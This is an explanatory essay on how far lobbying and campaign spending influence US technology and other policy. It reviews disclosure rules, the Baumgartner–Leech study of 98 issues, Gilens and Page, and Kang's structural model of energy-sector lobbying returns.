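# How Much Influence over Technology Policy Money Buys

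## How money enters policymaking and why its effect is hard to measure

Technology policy covers laws, rules and government decisions on matters such as telephone networks, personal data, digital currencies and artificial intelligence. Companies with a stake in those decisions spend money to shape them. So do trade associations, unions, rich individuals and campaign groups, sometimes against the companies and often alongside them. Political scientists and economists have tried for decades to measure how much this spending changes policy. Much of their evidence comes from the United States, where spenders have to publish part of what they pay.

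Organisations spent a record $5.3 billion on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, up from about $4.5 billion in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026). Lobbying here means contacting officials to influence a law, rule or decision, and the paid work that supports this contact. Election spending was higher. Two weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, the journalist Legum's *$1.4 billion in dark money* (2026) put total spending on them at about $13.4 billion.

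*Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), the best-known study of who wins policy fights, found little evidence that money decides them. It covered 98 randomly chosen US policy issues and more than 1,200 organisations. Groups with more resources were no more likely than poorer ones to end up on the winning side, so in effect the richer side won about half the time. Careful firms would be unlikely to waste billions of dollars year after year, but if they could buy laws outright, researchers would probably have found the pattern in the data.

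### The routes

The most direct route is to pay people to talk to officials. A company can keep lobbyists on its own staff or hire an outside firm. Outside firms took in $2.84 billion of the 2025 total, by Bloomberg Government's count. Lobbyists do much of their talking with government allies, officials who already share the group's goal and work for it from inside. Leech and colleagues think such allies may be the most valuable resource a group can have.

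Money can also go into elections. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court upheld limits on what a donor can give a candidate but struck down limits on what anyone spends independently of the candidate. In *Citizens United* (2010) it gave corporations the same right to spend independently. So there are two main kinds of committee. A political action committee (PAC) gives limited sums directly to candidates. A super PAC may raise and spend as much as it likes but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Its spending, usually on advertising for or against a candidate, is called independent expenditure. A hybrid PAC has one account of each type.

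Totals for this kind of spending depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Legum puts super PAC and hybrid PAC spending in the 2026 cycle at $7.4 billion, five times the 2018 figure, while McCreary (2026), in *Outside Groups Have Spent Nearly $2 Billion on Campaigns This Election Cycle*, gives a total of nearly $2 billion as of early October. Legum's figure seems to include everything the committees spent, and McCreary's only what outside groups spent on the campaigns themselves. The gap is too large to be explained by a couple of weeks of advertising.

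Advertisers who never ask for a vote have even more freedom. An advertisement that tells viewers to call their congressman and complain about taxes is an issue advertisement, and Legum's election totals exclude it if it airs on television or radio more than 60 days before the general election. Online and mailed versions are excluded regardless of when they run.

Nonprofit organisations that don't have to name their donors can pay for election advertising themselves or give the money to a super PAC. If they give it to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, and the original donors remain undisclosed. Legum traced $1.4 billion of 2026 midterm money to such nonprofits, more than six times the 2018 amount.

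Paid research is probably the hardest of these routes to see. A firm can fund a think tank's report or commission an economic forecast, and an official who reads it may take it for independent work. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), research counts as lobbying if the people preparing it intend, at that time, to use it in contacts with officials. A study that a firm funds to shift general opinion falls outside the definition, even if a lobbyist uses it a year later.

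### What US disclosure rules reveal and hide

Federal lobbyists report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays them, they make more than one contact with a covered official, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of their time for that client over some three-month period. Covered officials are members of Congress, their staff, and senior or politically appointed people in the executive branch. A lobbying firm must register if it earns more than $3,500 from the client in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000 in a quarter.

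The 20 percent test exempts a lot of lobbying from registration. In an example from U.S. House of Representatives guidance, one lawyer spends 15 percent of her time for a client on lobbying, including some contacts with officials, while a colleague spends 25 percent of his on it but contacts no officials. Neither meets the definition of a lobbyist, so their firm need not register for that client, however much the client pays for the lobbying.

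Those who do register file a report every quarter. It lists the client, the individual lobbyists, the specific issues and bills, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and a single sum of money, rounded to the nearest $10,000. (A firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000.) Twice a year lobbyists also list their political contributions. The quarterly report has no place to record which members of Congress they spoke to or how the money was divided among the issues.

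Reported lobbying totals can also exclude advertising that urges the public to lobby. In another of the guidance's examples, a corporation that wants a road bypass pays one firm to help write a strategy and another to place advertisements asking citizens to contact their representatives. It reports the cost of the strategy but not the media fees. Some organisations may choose to report under tax-law definitions instead, which include grassroots and state lobbying. Two companies with identical campaigns can therefore legally report different totals.

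The same rules make a national total hard to compute. A company that hires a lobbying firm reports the fee as an expense, and the firm reports it again as income. A company that belongs to a trade association must also report the share of its dues that the association spends on lobbying. The association reports its own spending, and any firm it hires reports the fee, so one dollar can be reported three times. Analysts have to remove the duplicates, and their totals differ. Another count for 2025 comes to about $5.1 billion.

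The reports that lobbyists do file are fairly accurate. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, checked a random sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of all such reports. About 22 percent of reports may have failed to properly disclose lobbyists' past government jobs. The law does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered and didn't, so these error rates don't cover the lawyers in the example above or the advisers who take care to avoid the lobbyist label.

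Election money has a separate regulator, the Federal Election Commission, which could not do most of its job throughout the midterm campaign. It needs four commissioners for a quorum and has lacked them since 1 May 2025. NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* (2026) reports that the commission cannot issue fines, audits or rules without four votes, and that 195 enforcement cases were waiting when the primaries had already begun. The commission still publishes candidates' financial reports, and the Congressional Research Service points out that campaign finance law remains in force, so a restored commission could enforce it later. On 1 December, four weeks after the election, a Senate committee voted to send two nominees to the full Senate, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026).

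### Three different questions

Whether money "works" in politics can mean whether it changes who wins, whether it is profitable for the spender, or whether it determines which issues officials consider at all. The answers can differ, and much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from treating these as one question.

Lobbying can be an excellent investment even if it barely changes how often a company wins. Suppose a chipmaker wants a tax credit worth $500 million to it, and Congress would enact the credit with a probability of 10 percent if the company did nothing. The company spends $1 million on lobbying, which raises the probability to 12 percent. It would still lose 88 times out of 100, and a researcher who tallied wins and losses would hardly notice the difference. But the two extra percentage points are worth $10 million on average, so the private return, which is the gain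 minus the cost as a share of the cost, is 900 percent. These numbers are invented but plausible.

Getting officials to consider an issue is a separate problem, because a group can fail at that stage without anyone voting against it. Leech and colleagues describe a 3 percent federal tax on telephone bills, which Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. In 1999 a coalition of nearly 100 groups, from telephone companies to consumer organisations, set out to abolish it. They had money, well-connected lobbyists, a popular cause and no organised opposition. The House passed their bill in May 2000 with two members voting against it, but Senate leaders had other priorities and put it off. An attempt in October to attach it to a spending bill failed when the president vetoed that bill for other reasons. By the next session, the budget surplus that had made abolishing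 the tax affordable was gone.

The coalition could hardly have had more support, but its proposal did not get a place on the Senate's schedule. Opponents of a proposal would welcome that result, because keeping it off the schedule leaves existing law in place. It also gives researchers very little to record.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Suppose a bank's PAC gives to a senator who has sided with banks for twenty years, and she sides with them again. The gift came before the vote but may not have affected it. This is a selection effect, a misleading correlation that arises because groups choose whom to fund and when to spend. Selection effects can also make money look useless or even harmful. Harvard reported spending 50 percent more on federal lobbying in 2025 than in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government, in a period when the administration was trying to cut its research funds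 and Congress raised the tax on the largest university endowments. Harvard spent more because it was in trouble, but the correlation alone could suggest that lobbying leads to tax increases.

Spending by one side can also lead its opponents to spend more, and this counter-mobilisation can completely hide a large effect. In a simple model, one side spends *x*, the other spends *y*, and the first side's chance of winning is *p* = *x* / (*x* + *y*). If each spends $10 million, *p* is one half. If the first side doubles its budget and nobody reacts, *p* rises to two thirds. If the opponents double theirs too, *p* falls back to one half, and a researcher looking at the final figures sees $20 million more spent and no change in the odds. Yet a side that stopped spending while the other continued would have no chance of winning. Real opponents may also respond with something other than money. When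 American banks tried to stop credit unions (nonprofit lenders owned by their members) from expanding, the credit unions relied on their small-town image and the backing of their own federal regulator, and Leech and colleagues report that the banks kept losing.

Lobbying reports are also hard to interpret because they give one sum per client. If a technology company lists privacy, tariffs and corporate tax and reports $2 million for the quarter, outsiders cannot tell whether it spent $1.9 million on privacy or almost nothing. This is why Bloomberg Government counts filings to track which subjects grew in 2025. Filings that mention trade rose by 42 percent, from 5,712 to 8,109, but the amount spent on trade is unknown. Campaign contributions are also hard to tie to a single issue. A PAC supports a member of Congress for a whole election cycle, during which the member deals with hundreds of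 matters, and the group wins some of them and loses others.

Some policies were decided before the period a study covers. Credit unions pay no income tax, and bankers would have liked to reopen that question, but one of their lobbyists admitted that no one wanted to tax "mom and pop". A study that begins in 1999 records little spending on the exemption and no decision about it, because it was already law, although it may be worth more to credit unions than anything Congress debated that year. The data also leave out whatever money, argument or luck helped win the exemption.

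The last obstacle is how researchers score success. Many compare what a group wanted with what the government decided, a measure known as preference attainment. It is easy to apply to hundreds of groups, but it does not show that the group caused the result. For example, six years after the Senate let the telephone tax repeal bill die, federal courts ruled that the tax could not legally apply to long-distance calls as companies then billed them, and the tax agency stopped collecting it on those calls. A researcher using this measure would have recorded a defeat for the coalition in 2000 and a partial victory in 2006, even though the votes its lobbyists had worked for in Congress played no part in the change.

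### Which research designs help

Older research was badly exposed to these problems. *Studying Organizational Advocacy and Influence* (Hojnacki, Kimball and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 110 books and articles and contrasted them with work from before 1996, which had measured effort by PAC gifts and results by recorded votes in Congress. Few organisations give to campaigns at all, and most of what lobbyists do has little to do with the final vote. Some later studies improved on this work by using panel data, which follow the same legislators over several years, to see whether a member's votes shift when the gifts do. This removes the part of the selection effect that comes from fixed opinions, but it does not help if a member changes her mind and donors notice and start giving.

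Choosing issues at random avoids one source of bias, because researchers who choose cases from the newspapers will pick scandals and famous battles in which money was conspicuous. If researchers using a random sample also add up the resources of everyone who wants the same outcome, which Leech and colleagues call a side, they include opponents' spending in the comparison and can at least see counter-mobilisation. But they are still measuring preference attainment, meaning whether a side got the outcome it wanted. Even if they find that the richer side wins no more often, they can't tell what would have happened had that side spent less.

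Measuring the effect of lobbying requires some variation in spending or contact that the group did not choose. In a field experiment, an organisation draws lots to decide which legislators its lobbyist will visit, and the researcher compares them with the rest. The random draw removes selection effects, so the difference between the two sets of legislators can be attributed to the visits. But such an experiment covers only one group using one tactic on one bill, and a company with $500 million at stake is unlikely to leave half the legislature unlobbied for a study.

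A natural experiment uses an outside event in place of a researcher's intervention. *Citizens United* is a candidate. Before 2010 some states banned independent expenditures by corporations and others did not, so the ruling changed the law only in the states with bans. A researcher can compare how policy changed afterwards in the two groups. This method can study higher-stakes policies than an experiment can, but it requires that nothing else affecting policy happened in the states with bans at the same time, which is open to dispute.

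Structural models describe selection and counter-mobilisation in equations. The researcher writes down how a group decides what to spend, given what it stands to gain, its odds if it does nothing and what it expects opponents to do, and then finds the values that best reproduce the recorded spending and outcomes. With further assumptions, the model can even divide a client's single spending total among several bills. Only this design estimates how much a dollar raises the probability of success across a whole legislature. But the estimate depends on the equations, and two reasonable sets of equations may fit the same data about equally well.

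All of these methods mostly miss decisions made before the data begin and proposals that were never scheduled for consideration. A sample of issues that lobbyists are already working on leaves out any issue that no one managed to raise. Hojnacki and colleagues found that studies of how groups affect the agenda were still rare, so the evidence is thinnest on which issues officials consider at all.

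## Does the better-funded side win?

The claim that the richer side wins about half the time rests on one project by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech. They presented early results in a 2007 paper by Leech and colleagues, and the full account in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). The book gives money a somewhat larger role than the paper did.

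### How they drew and scored the sample

Nobody keeps a list of everything lobbyists are working on, so the team had to build one from the disclosure reports that organisations file with Congress. An organisation fills in a separate section for each issue area it lobbies on, and the team sampled sections, so the busiest lobbying organisations were the most likely to be chosen. They then found a lobbyist on the organisation's own staff and asked which federal issue that person had worked on most recently, meaning the last phone call or document they had dealt with. That issue went into the sample, however obscure it was. The 98 issues include permanent normal trade relations with China and a drug benefit for Medicare patients, but also a ban on trade in bear organs and the rules for paying social workers in nursing facilities.

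For each issue, the team asked who else was involved and tried to interview a leading advocate from every side. They held 315 interviews between 1999 and 2002 and identified 214 sides. An issue usually had two sides, one defending the status quo. About 40 percent of the 2,221 main participants were government officials. Most of these officials were already campaigning for one side, and very few were neutral. The team followed each issue through the rest of the Congress in which they found it and all of the next, about four years in total.

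The study measured each organisation's lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership, overall finances and the number of recent government officials among its lobbyists. The average business in the sample reported spending about $1 million on lobbying over six months, compared with $177,000 for the average citizen group (one with no tie to a business or profession).

Scoring success was simpler. A side got 2 if it achieved everything it wanted, 1 if it achieved part of it and 0 if it achieved nothing, and every member received its side's score. A group that wanted no change scored 2 if nothing changed. A separate index added up success on six kinds of goal, such as changes to the federal budget or to the reach of government authority. The team scored both measures at the end of each of the two Congresses.

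### What they found

A correlation runs from -1 to +1, and zero means two things do not rise and fall together. In the 2007 paper, the correlations between a group's resources and the first measure of success range from -0.09, for having many members, to +0.08, for being a business of any size. The correlation is -0.02 for lobbying spending and -0.03 for campaign contributions. In the book, which uses slightly revised data, the range is -0.04 to +0.06.

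Adding up the resources of everyone on a side made little difference. The team also checked, issue by issue, how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level government allies | 55 | 56% |
| Former officials as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Finances of associations | 64 | 55% |
| Membership | 64 | 53% |
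| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52% |
| Finances of businesses | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| High-level government allies | 31 | 45% |

None of these figures differs significantly from an even chance. Leech and colleagues reason that if money bought results, the richer side would win 80 percent of the time, or at least 60. Their data rule out 80 percent but not 60, because a result of 52 percent from 64 issues has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. If money gave a moderate edge, the results would look much like this table.

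The table also leaves out a third of the sample. Seventeen issues had no active conflict, on eight all sides had the same outcome, and on another eight an organised side faced only government officials, whose resources the team could not compare. So the percentages exclude the telephone tax, the team's favourite example of a rich coalition that failed.

In the 2007 paper, the only resource significantly related to a side's success was its number of mid-level government allies, meaning committee leaders in Congress and senior officials in the departments. This relationship held only for outcomes in the second Congress, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.17. In the book, it holds on three of the four measures. According to the book's text, rank-and-file allies also helped, but its table gives that correlation a minus sign.

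### Why the money cancels out

Banks and credit unions have fought for decades over how loosely to define the link, such as an employer or a school district, that a credit union's members must share. In 1999 the credit unions wanted rules that would make it easier to merge and to open branches in more communities. The American Bankers Association opposed them, with contacts in every congressional district, a very large PAC and many lobbyists. The credit unions had a small-town image and their own regulator, advantages the banks could not easily buy. The bankers' only gains came in court, and those rulings just sent the question back to Congress, which could rewrite the law.

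One case proves little, but the authors give three general reasons why resources and results come apart.

Well-funded and poorly funded groups are often on the same side. Telephone companies paid for the entire campaign against the telephone tax and recruited consumer and Mexican-American organisations, which had their own reasons to oppose it, to sign letters and appear at press conferences. In a campaign to fund AIDS drugs for uninsured patients, drug companies contributed $5,000 each and activist groups $500 each, although they were usually opponents. Across the sample, the correlation between an organisation's resources and those of its allies was between 0.05 and 0.30. Comparing individual groups' wealth with their success can therefore miss the influence of money. If a company with $10 million and a charity with $100,000 win together, and a similar pair loses, wealth and success are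 uncorrelated, whatever effect the companies' money had.

Counter-mobilisation can explain why the richer side doesn't win more often. On issues with organised interests on both sides, the resources behind change and those behind the status quo had a correlation of about 0.4. In the China trade fight, the House Democrats' vote-counting operation worked for the opponents, but the supporters had the White House, three former presidents, much of American business and the Republicans in both chambers, and they won.

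The last reason is that policy often stays the same. It had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. A poor group that wants no change will therefore often win while spending little, and a rich one that wants a new law will often lose. Of the 40 issues where policy did change, 27 saw significant change and 13 modest change. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that change on 40 percent of issues is a high rate for Washington, so the figure needn't mean that lobbyists are ineffectual.

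### What happens when one side is much richer

The effect of money is hard to see when neither side has much more of it. Baumgartner and colleagues therefore combined ten measures of resources into an index and subtracted the opponents' score from each side's own. Only 19 issues were badly lopsided. Defenders of the status quo were much richer on seven of them and kept it on six. Challengers were much richer on the other twelve and got some change on five.

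The book's conclusion from both results, that the wealthy tend to win, seems wrong for the challengers. Five of twelve is 42 percent, about the same as the rate of policy change on contested issues where the sides were roughly matched (26 of 61). The samples are tiny, but they weakly suggest that a large advantage helped defenders and did very little for challengers.

In a statistical model that also accounts for government allies and opponents, relative resources affect the outcome for both defenders and challengers of existing law. As relative resources rise from the 20th to the 80th percentile, defenders' estimated chance of keeping the law unchanged over two years rises from 76 to 94 percent, and challengers' estimated chance of winning at least some change rises from 17 to 32 percent. The authors call the effect modest, but that is a matter of judgment, since the defenders' risk of losing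 falls by three quarters and the challengers' chance of winning nearly doubles. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

Neither estimate shows that the money caused the result, because the model does not correct for selection effects.

The president mattered more than money. When the administration was pushing for change, the estimated chance that the status quo would survive two years dropped from 88 to 29 percent. In a fight over AIDS drugs for Africa, the president helped the side with fewer resources win. Human rights and AIDS groups wanted a provision that would let manufacturers make generic versions without paying licence fees to the patent owners. The drug industry's trade association was near the top of the study's resource scale, and ACT UP, an activist group with no lobbyists and reportedly no paid staff, was near the bottom.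 Many other citizen groups had joined ACT UP, which made the gap between the two sides much smaller, but the drug companies still had more. After they got Congress to drop the provision from a trade bill, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

Business won nine of the eleven issues on which it faced labour unions, but only nine of the sixteen on which it faced coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations.

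### Three objections to the study

Every issue in the sample had at least one lobbyist working on it, so the study cannot show whether money keeps subjects from coming up. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes the book's own remark that the concerns of the poor are missing. Baumgartner and colleagues reply that their sample reaches further than earlier ones because it includes many proposals that no official had agreed to consider. They otherwise concede the point and give evidence for it. In polls from those years the public named crime, the economy, international affairs and education among its main concerns, while lobbyists were working on health, the environment, transport and banking. The organisations whose lobbyists named the issues were also significantly wealthier than the others involved in them. So it is quite possible that money has little effect on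 who wins a dispute but a strong effect on which disputes take place.

The sample also leans towards Congress. The lawyers and engineers who deal with agencies on technical rules often don't count as lobbyists and don't work in the offices that the team called. Much of technology policy consists of such rules, so the 50 percent figure may not apply to it.

The second objection is that four years is too short. Lobbyists had been active on 62 of the issues before the study's first two-year period and stayed active after it, so the team may have observed only a small part of each campaign. The team replies that waiting longer would probably not change the picture much, because policy changed on only ten more issues in the second Congress, and many of the rest were such low priorities that policy on them might never change. This is a guess, and the team admits that it cannot know how the unresolved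 campaigns will end. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues have since returned to the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, to ask whether the winners are still the winners and whether business has gained on citizen groups. Their conference abstract reports no results.

The hardest objection concerns what happened before 1999. If wealthy interests had already shaped the law to suit themselves, there would be no reason to expect them to win each new adjustment as well. Here the authors agree entirely, and they use the point to explain their own result. They compare policy to a share price that moves up and down around its true value: each movement is hard to predict, and none of them reveals whether the value itself favours the rich. Their example is student loans. Banks lent the money and collected fees while the federal government guaranteed repayment, and the banks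 successfully defended this arrangement in one Congress after another. (Congress ended it in 2010, after the book came out.)

A 50 percent win rate for the richer side is what we would expect if money had no influence on policy, but also if it had a great deal of influence and current law already reflected the balance of power. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, which weakens its headline finding. It still provides evidence on whether a richer side can expect to win the next fight, which is useful to someone deciding whether to fund a campaign.

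### Other studies, and other measures of influence

Later research has not settled on an answer. *Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) reviews the studies and finds contradictory results even among those that measure success in the same way. Several found that resources had no effect on how closely policy matched lobbyists' preferences. Heike Klüver's 2013 book on lobbying in the European Union found that success rose with the economic power of a whole camp but fell with that of an individual member. The finding about camps contradicts the American result for sides.

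Amy McKay reanalysed other scholars' interviews with Washington lobbyists from the 1980s. According to Oeri and colleagues' summary of her 2012 article, an organisation's resources explained hardly any of the variation in its success, whether she measured success by preference attainment or by the lobbyists' own assessments. Several lobbying activities did predict success, but only a few of them, namely working in several venues at once and taking part in PACs, were more common among richer organisations. Money might therefore help indirectly, by paying for activities that work. McKay's evidence for this link is thin, though, because she compared money with activities and activities with success separately.

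Oeri and colleagues applied three measures of influence to the same organisations to test how far the answer depends on the measure. They surveyed 680 organisations that had taken part in consultations on Swiss energy policy, and 312 gave usable answers. Each reported its yearly budget for political purposes on a seven-step scale, from under 5,000 Swiss francs to over a million. Each also rated its own influence and listed the organisations it considered influential. For the third measure, preference attainment, the researchers compared the positions that organisations had submitted on 44 questions in two major energy and climate bills with what parliament passed.

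Organisations with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential, and others agreed, mentioning them about 50 percent more often for each step up the budget scale. Yet the same organisations were slightly less likely to get what they had asked for, with odds about 5 percent lower per step. Whether money appears to buy influence therefore depends on whether researchers survey opinions or compare organisations' positions with laws.

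Neither result is very secure. Peers may name the organisations they see most often, and a large budget buys visibility. The negative result disappears if political staff or total budget replaces political budget in the analysis. It may also arise because organisations spend more when a bill threatens them. And 18 of the 44 questions come from a consultation on a climate law that Swiss voters rejected in 2021, so some of the organisations counted as attaining their preferences got nothing in the end. The survey does establish that a reputation for influence is weak evidence of winning, at least in Switzerland. More than half of the organisations had no mentions, and there was no common trend between mentions and preferences attained.

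### The contrary finding: Gilens and Page

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years. For each question they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, an income of about $146,000 in 2012. They also recorded the positions of about 40 interest groups and industries, chosen for their reputation for power or their heavy lobbying.

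The preferences of middle-income people predicted policy quite well on their own, but their effect almost vanished when Gilens and Page added the preferences of affluent people and the positions of interest groups to the model. On a comparable scale, the coefficients were 0.76 for affluent people, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for middle-income people, the last statistically indistinguishable from zero. Proposed changes became policy about 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent people supported them and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did. Business groups had roughly twice the effect of mass-membership groups. The status quo was also strong, and even changes that 80 percent of the public supported failed more often than they succeeded.

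Critics objected that rich and middle-income people seldom disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, and the average gap in support between them was only about 11 percentage points. This overlap also makes it hard for a statistical model to separate the influence of the two groups. In 2015 Omar Bashir simulated the original test and concluded that it tends to greatly understate the influence of the middle.

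Gilens and Page answered that counting wins is the wrong test. Even if officials listened only to the affluent, middle-income people would get what they wanted by coincidence whenever the two groups agreed. The objection is fair, and the problem is common in studies of preference attainment. But their own conclusion therefore rests on a fairly small number of real disagreements, plus differences in how strongly each group felt.

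Most of this dispute is about income rather than political spending. Someone at the 90th percentile of income is typically a well-paid professional who gives little or nothing to campaigns. The finding on interest groups bears more directly on what money buys. It has also held up better, because the groups' positions were hardly correlated with public opinion, which avoids the overlap problem. But Gilens and Page coded where groups stood on each question, not how much the groups spent on it. Their result shows that powerful groups tend to be on the winning side, but it gives no estimate of what would happen if one of them doubled its budget.

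### Can both studies be right?

In the Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox*, Lee Drutman and two co-authors offer an explanation for why studies disagree about whether money wins. More than 10,000 organisations pay for lobbying in Washington each year, and they argue that almost all of them struggle to get noticed. Only a small top tier can afford dozens of lobbyists who are present everywhere, all year round. Gilens and Page mostly looked at that tier, which generally gets its way. Baumgartner and his co-authors looked at a much wider population, in which an extra lobbyist or an extra $100,000 makes no consistent difference.

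Their data do show a stable group of top spenders. Among businesses, the 100 biggest spenders accounted for between 37 and 48 percent of all lobbying expenditure each year from 1998 to 2012. In 1999, 76 percent of the top 100 had been there the year before, and by 2012 the share was 91 percent. The spending needed to enter the top 100 roughly doubled between 1998 and 2009, from $2.36 million to $4.93 million in 2012 dollars. These figures don't measure whether the top 100 win more often than other organisations.

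Baumgartner and colleagues had already run something close to that test. They counted how many members of each side appeared on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbying organisations, which Gilens and Page also drew on. The correlation between this count and success was about -0.03 after two years and -0.02 after four. On 17 issues, organisations from the list were on opposite sides. These results don't fit Drutman's explanation well, because the two studies looked at the same powerful groups on different issues. Gilens and Page studied questions that pollsters thought worth asking the public, while Baumgartner and colleagues took a random sample of the issues lobbyists were working on, many of which pollsters had never heard of. Gilens and Page's index also subtracts the number of groups against a change from the number in favour, so it measures how united the powerful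 groups were, which a count of each side's allies does not.

The two studies' findings are also closer than their reputations suggest. Gilens and Page's full model explains about 7 percent of the variation in whether policies were adopted. Baumgartner and colleagues, summarizing their book, write that resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

Drutman and his co-authors also suggest that a top-tier organisation's constant presence may discourage opponents from taking it on at all. Neither data set can be used to check this. If they are right, some of the most valuable results of a large lobbying budget come from deterring opponents.

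## Small changes in the odds and large private returns

Lobbying pays if the change in probability it produces, multiplied by the policy's value to the company, exceeds its cost. The imaginary chipmaker met this test when it spent $1 million to raise the odds of a $500 million tax credit from 10 to 12 percent. Dividing the cost by the value gives the change in probability needed to break even. A firm that spends $300,000 lobbying for a rule worth $600 million to it breaks even if it raises the odds by 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000.

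Both sides of a fight can make this calculation, and each has to account for what the other will spend. In a simple model from the economist Gordon Tullock, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Suppose two firms want opposite decisions on a rule, and each has $100 million at stake. If the rival spends *y*, a firm that spends *x* can expect to gain 100*x* / (*x* + *y*) − *x*, in millions. It should keep spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar, which happens when 100*y* / (*x* + *y*)² = 1. The firms are identical, so *x* = *y*, and each spends $25 million.

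Each firm then wins half the time, as it would if neither had spent anything. Each still earns a private return of 100 percent, paying $25 million for an expected $50 million, because a firm that stopped spending while its rival continued would certainly lose. Together the firms spend half the value of what they are competing for.

Tullock's general version of the contest raises each side's spending to a power, which sets how sharply the result responds to money. The example above uses a power of 1. With a power of 3, each firm would spend $75 million for an even chance of $100 million, losing $25 million on average. Parisi (2013), in *The Political Advocacy Paradox*, points out that rational players would stay out of such a contest, but then anyone who did enter would win the prize. He thinks this may be why firms join and leave political fights so erratically.

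### Kang's study of energy lobbying

Karam Kang, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied a model of this kind to real data. For *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2015), she collected the proposals on energy companies that members introduced in the 2007–2008 Congress, leaving out annual spending bills. She tracked proposals rather than bills because Congress often moves a proposal from a failing bill to one that will pass. One energy bill failed, for example, but its tax credit for solar power became law as part of the 2008 bank rescue. Kang used software to match passages that appeared in several bills, and identified 538 policies in 445 bills. Congress enacted 45 of the policies, and 387 never reached the floor of either chamber.

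Kang's model has four coalitions, made up of 42 large companies and trade associations in coal, oil and gas, nuclear power and renewable energy. Congress enacted 23 percent of the 188 policies on which all four coalitions lobbied, and fewer than 1 percent of the other 350. That gap doesn't by itself show the effect of lobbying, because coalitions tend to lobby on proposals that have a real chance of passing. Kang therefore had to estimate what would have happened without the lobbying.

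She gives each policy a probability *π* of becoming law if nobody lobbies. With lobbying, the probability becomes

*p* = (*π* + *F*) / (1 + *F* + *A*)

where *F* is the supporters' combined effort and *A* the opponents'. This is Tullock's share of spending with a head start for each side. Supporters begin with *π* and opponents with 1 − *π*, and lobbying adds to these stakes. A coalition's effort is its spending raised to the power 0.29, times a constant that is different for supporters and opponents. Because the power is well below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

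To divide each coalition's reported total among the policies, Kang assumes that every coalition spends on a policy until the last dollar brings one dollar of expected benefit. She then looks for the values that best reproduce which policies passed, who lobbied on them and each coalition's total spending.

On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by 0.05 percentage points. Over the 460 policies on which at least one coalition lobbied, this adds up to about a quarter of one law, for roughly $207 million of spending. The largest effect on any single policy was 0.4 points. When both sides lobbied, opponents cancelled out about 20 percent of the combined effect, so opposition doesn't explain most of the weakness. Lobbying changed the odds very little even when it was unopposed.

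The table gives Kang's estimates for a coalition that lobbies alone, when its spending has the most effect. That happens when supporters lobby for a policy that would otherwise have no chance of passing, or opponents lobby against one that would otherwise certainly pass. Each break-even value is the spending divided by the change in probability, ignoring the $5,000 fixed cost that Kang assumes for starting to lobby on a policy.

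| Spending | Supporter's effect (points) | Policy must be worth | Opponent's effect (points) | Policy must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | +0.005 | $20 million | −0.12 | $0.8 million |
| $66,000 | +0.017 | $390 million | −0.40 | $17 million |
| $3 million | +0.050 | $6 billion | −1.19 | $250 million |

Kang's summary figure is that a group needs $3 million or more to move a policy by 1.2 points if no one else lobbies, but this applies only to opponents. A supporter spending the same amount has about a twentieth of the effect. The gap may come from her choice of equation, because supporters and opponents were about equally effective when she estimated the model with a different one. The average effect of lobbying was still tiny in that version, at 0.04 points.

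These small effects are profitable because the policies are worth so much. Kang estimates that the average policy was worth $522 million to the nuclear coalition, $549 million to renewables, $802 million to coal and $824 million to oil and gas. Average returns on lobbying were between 137 and 152 percent. The coal coalition spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on, and its return of 146 percent implies an expected benefit of about $717,000. For a policy worth $802 million, a change in probability of only 0.09 percentage points produces that benefit.

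The values are estimates too, since no company publishes what a clause in a bill is worth to it. Kang's one outside check was a set of 27 policies, mostly grants and loans for renewable energy, for which the bill stated how much the government would spend. The average was $736 million, compared with her estimate of $770 million for a policy aimed directly at the renewables coalition.

The estimated return is positive partly because the model assumes that a coalition lobbies on a policy only if it expects to gain more than it spends. We can therefore use the data to estimate how large the return is if companies judge their gains correctly, but not to test whether they do. The size of the return also depends on the model's assumptions. Across Kang's alternative versions, the average effect of lobbying stays small, from 0.02 to 0.34 percentage points, and the return stays positive, from 59 to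 169 percent.

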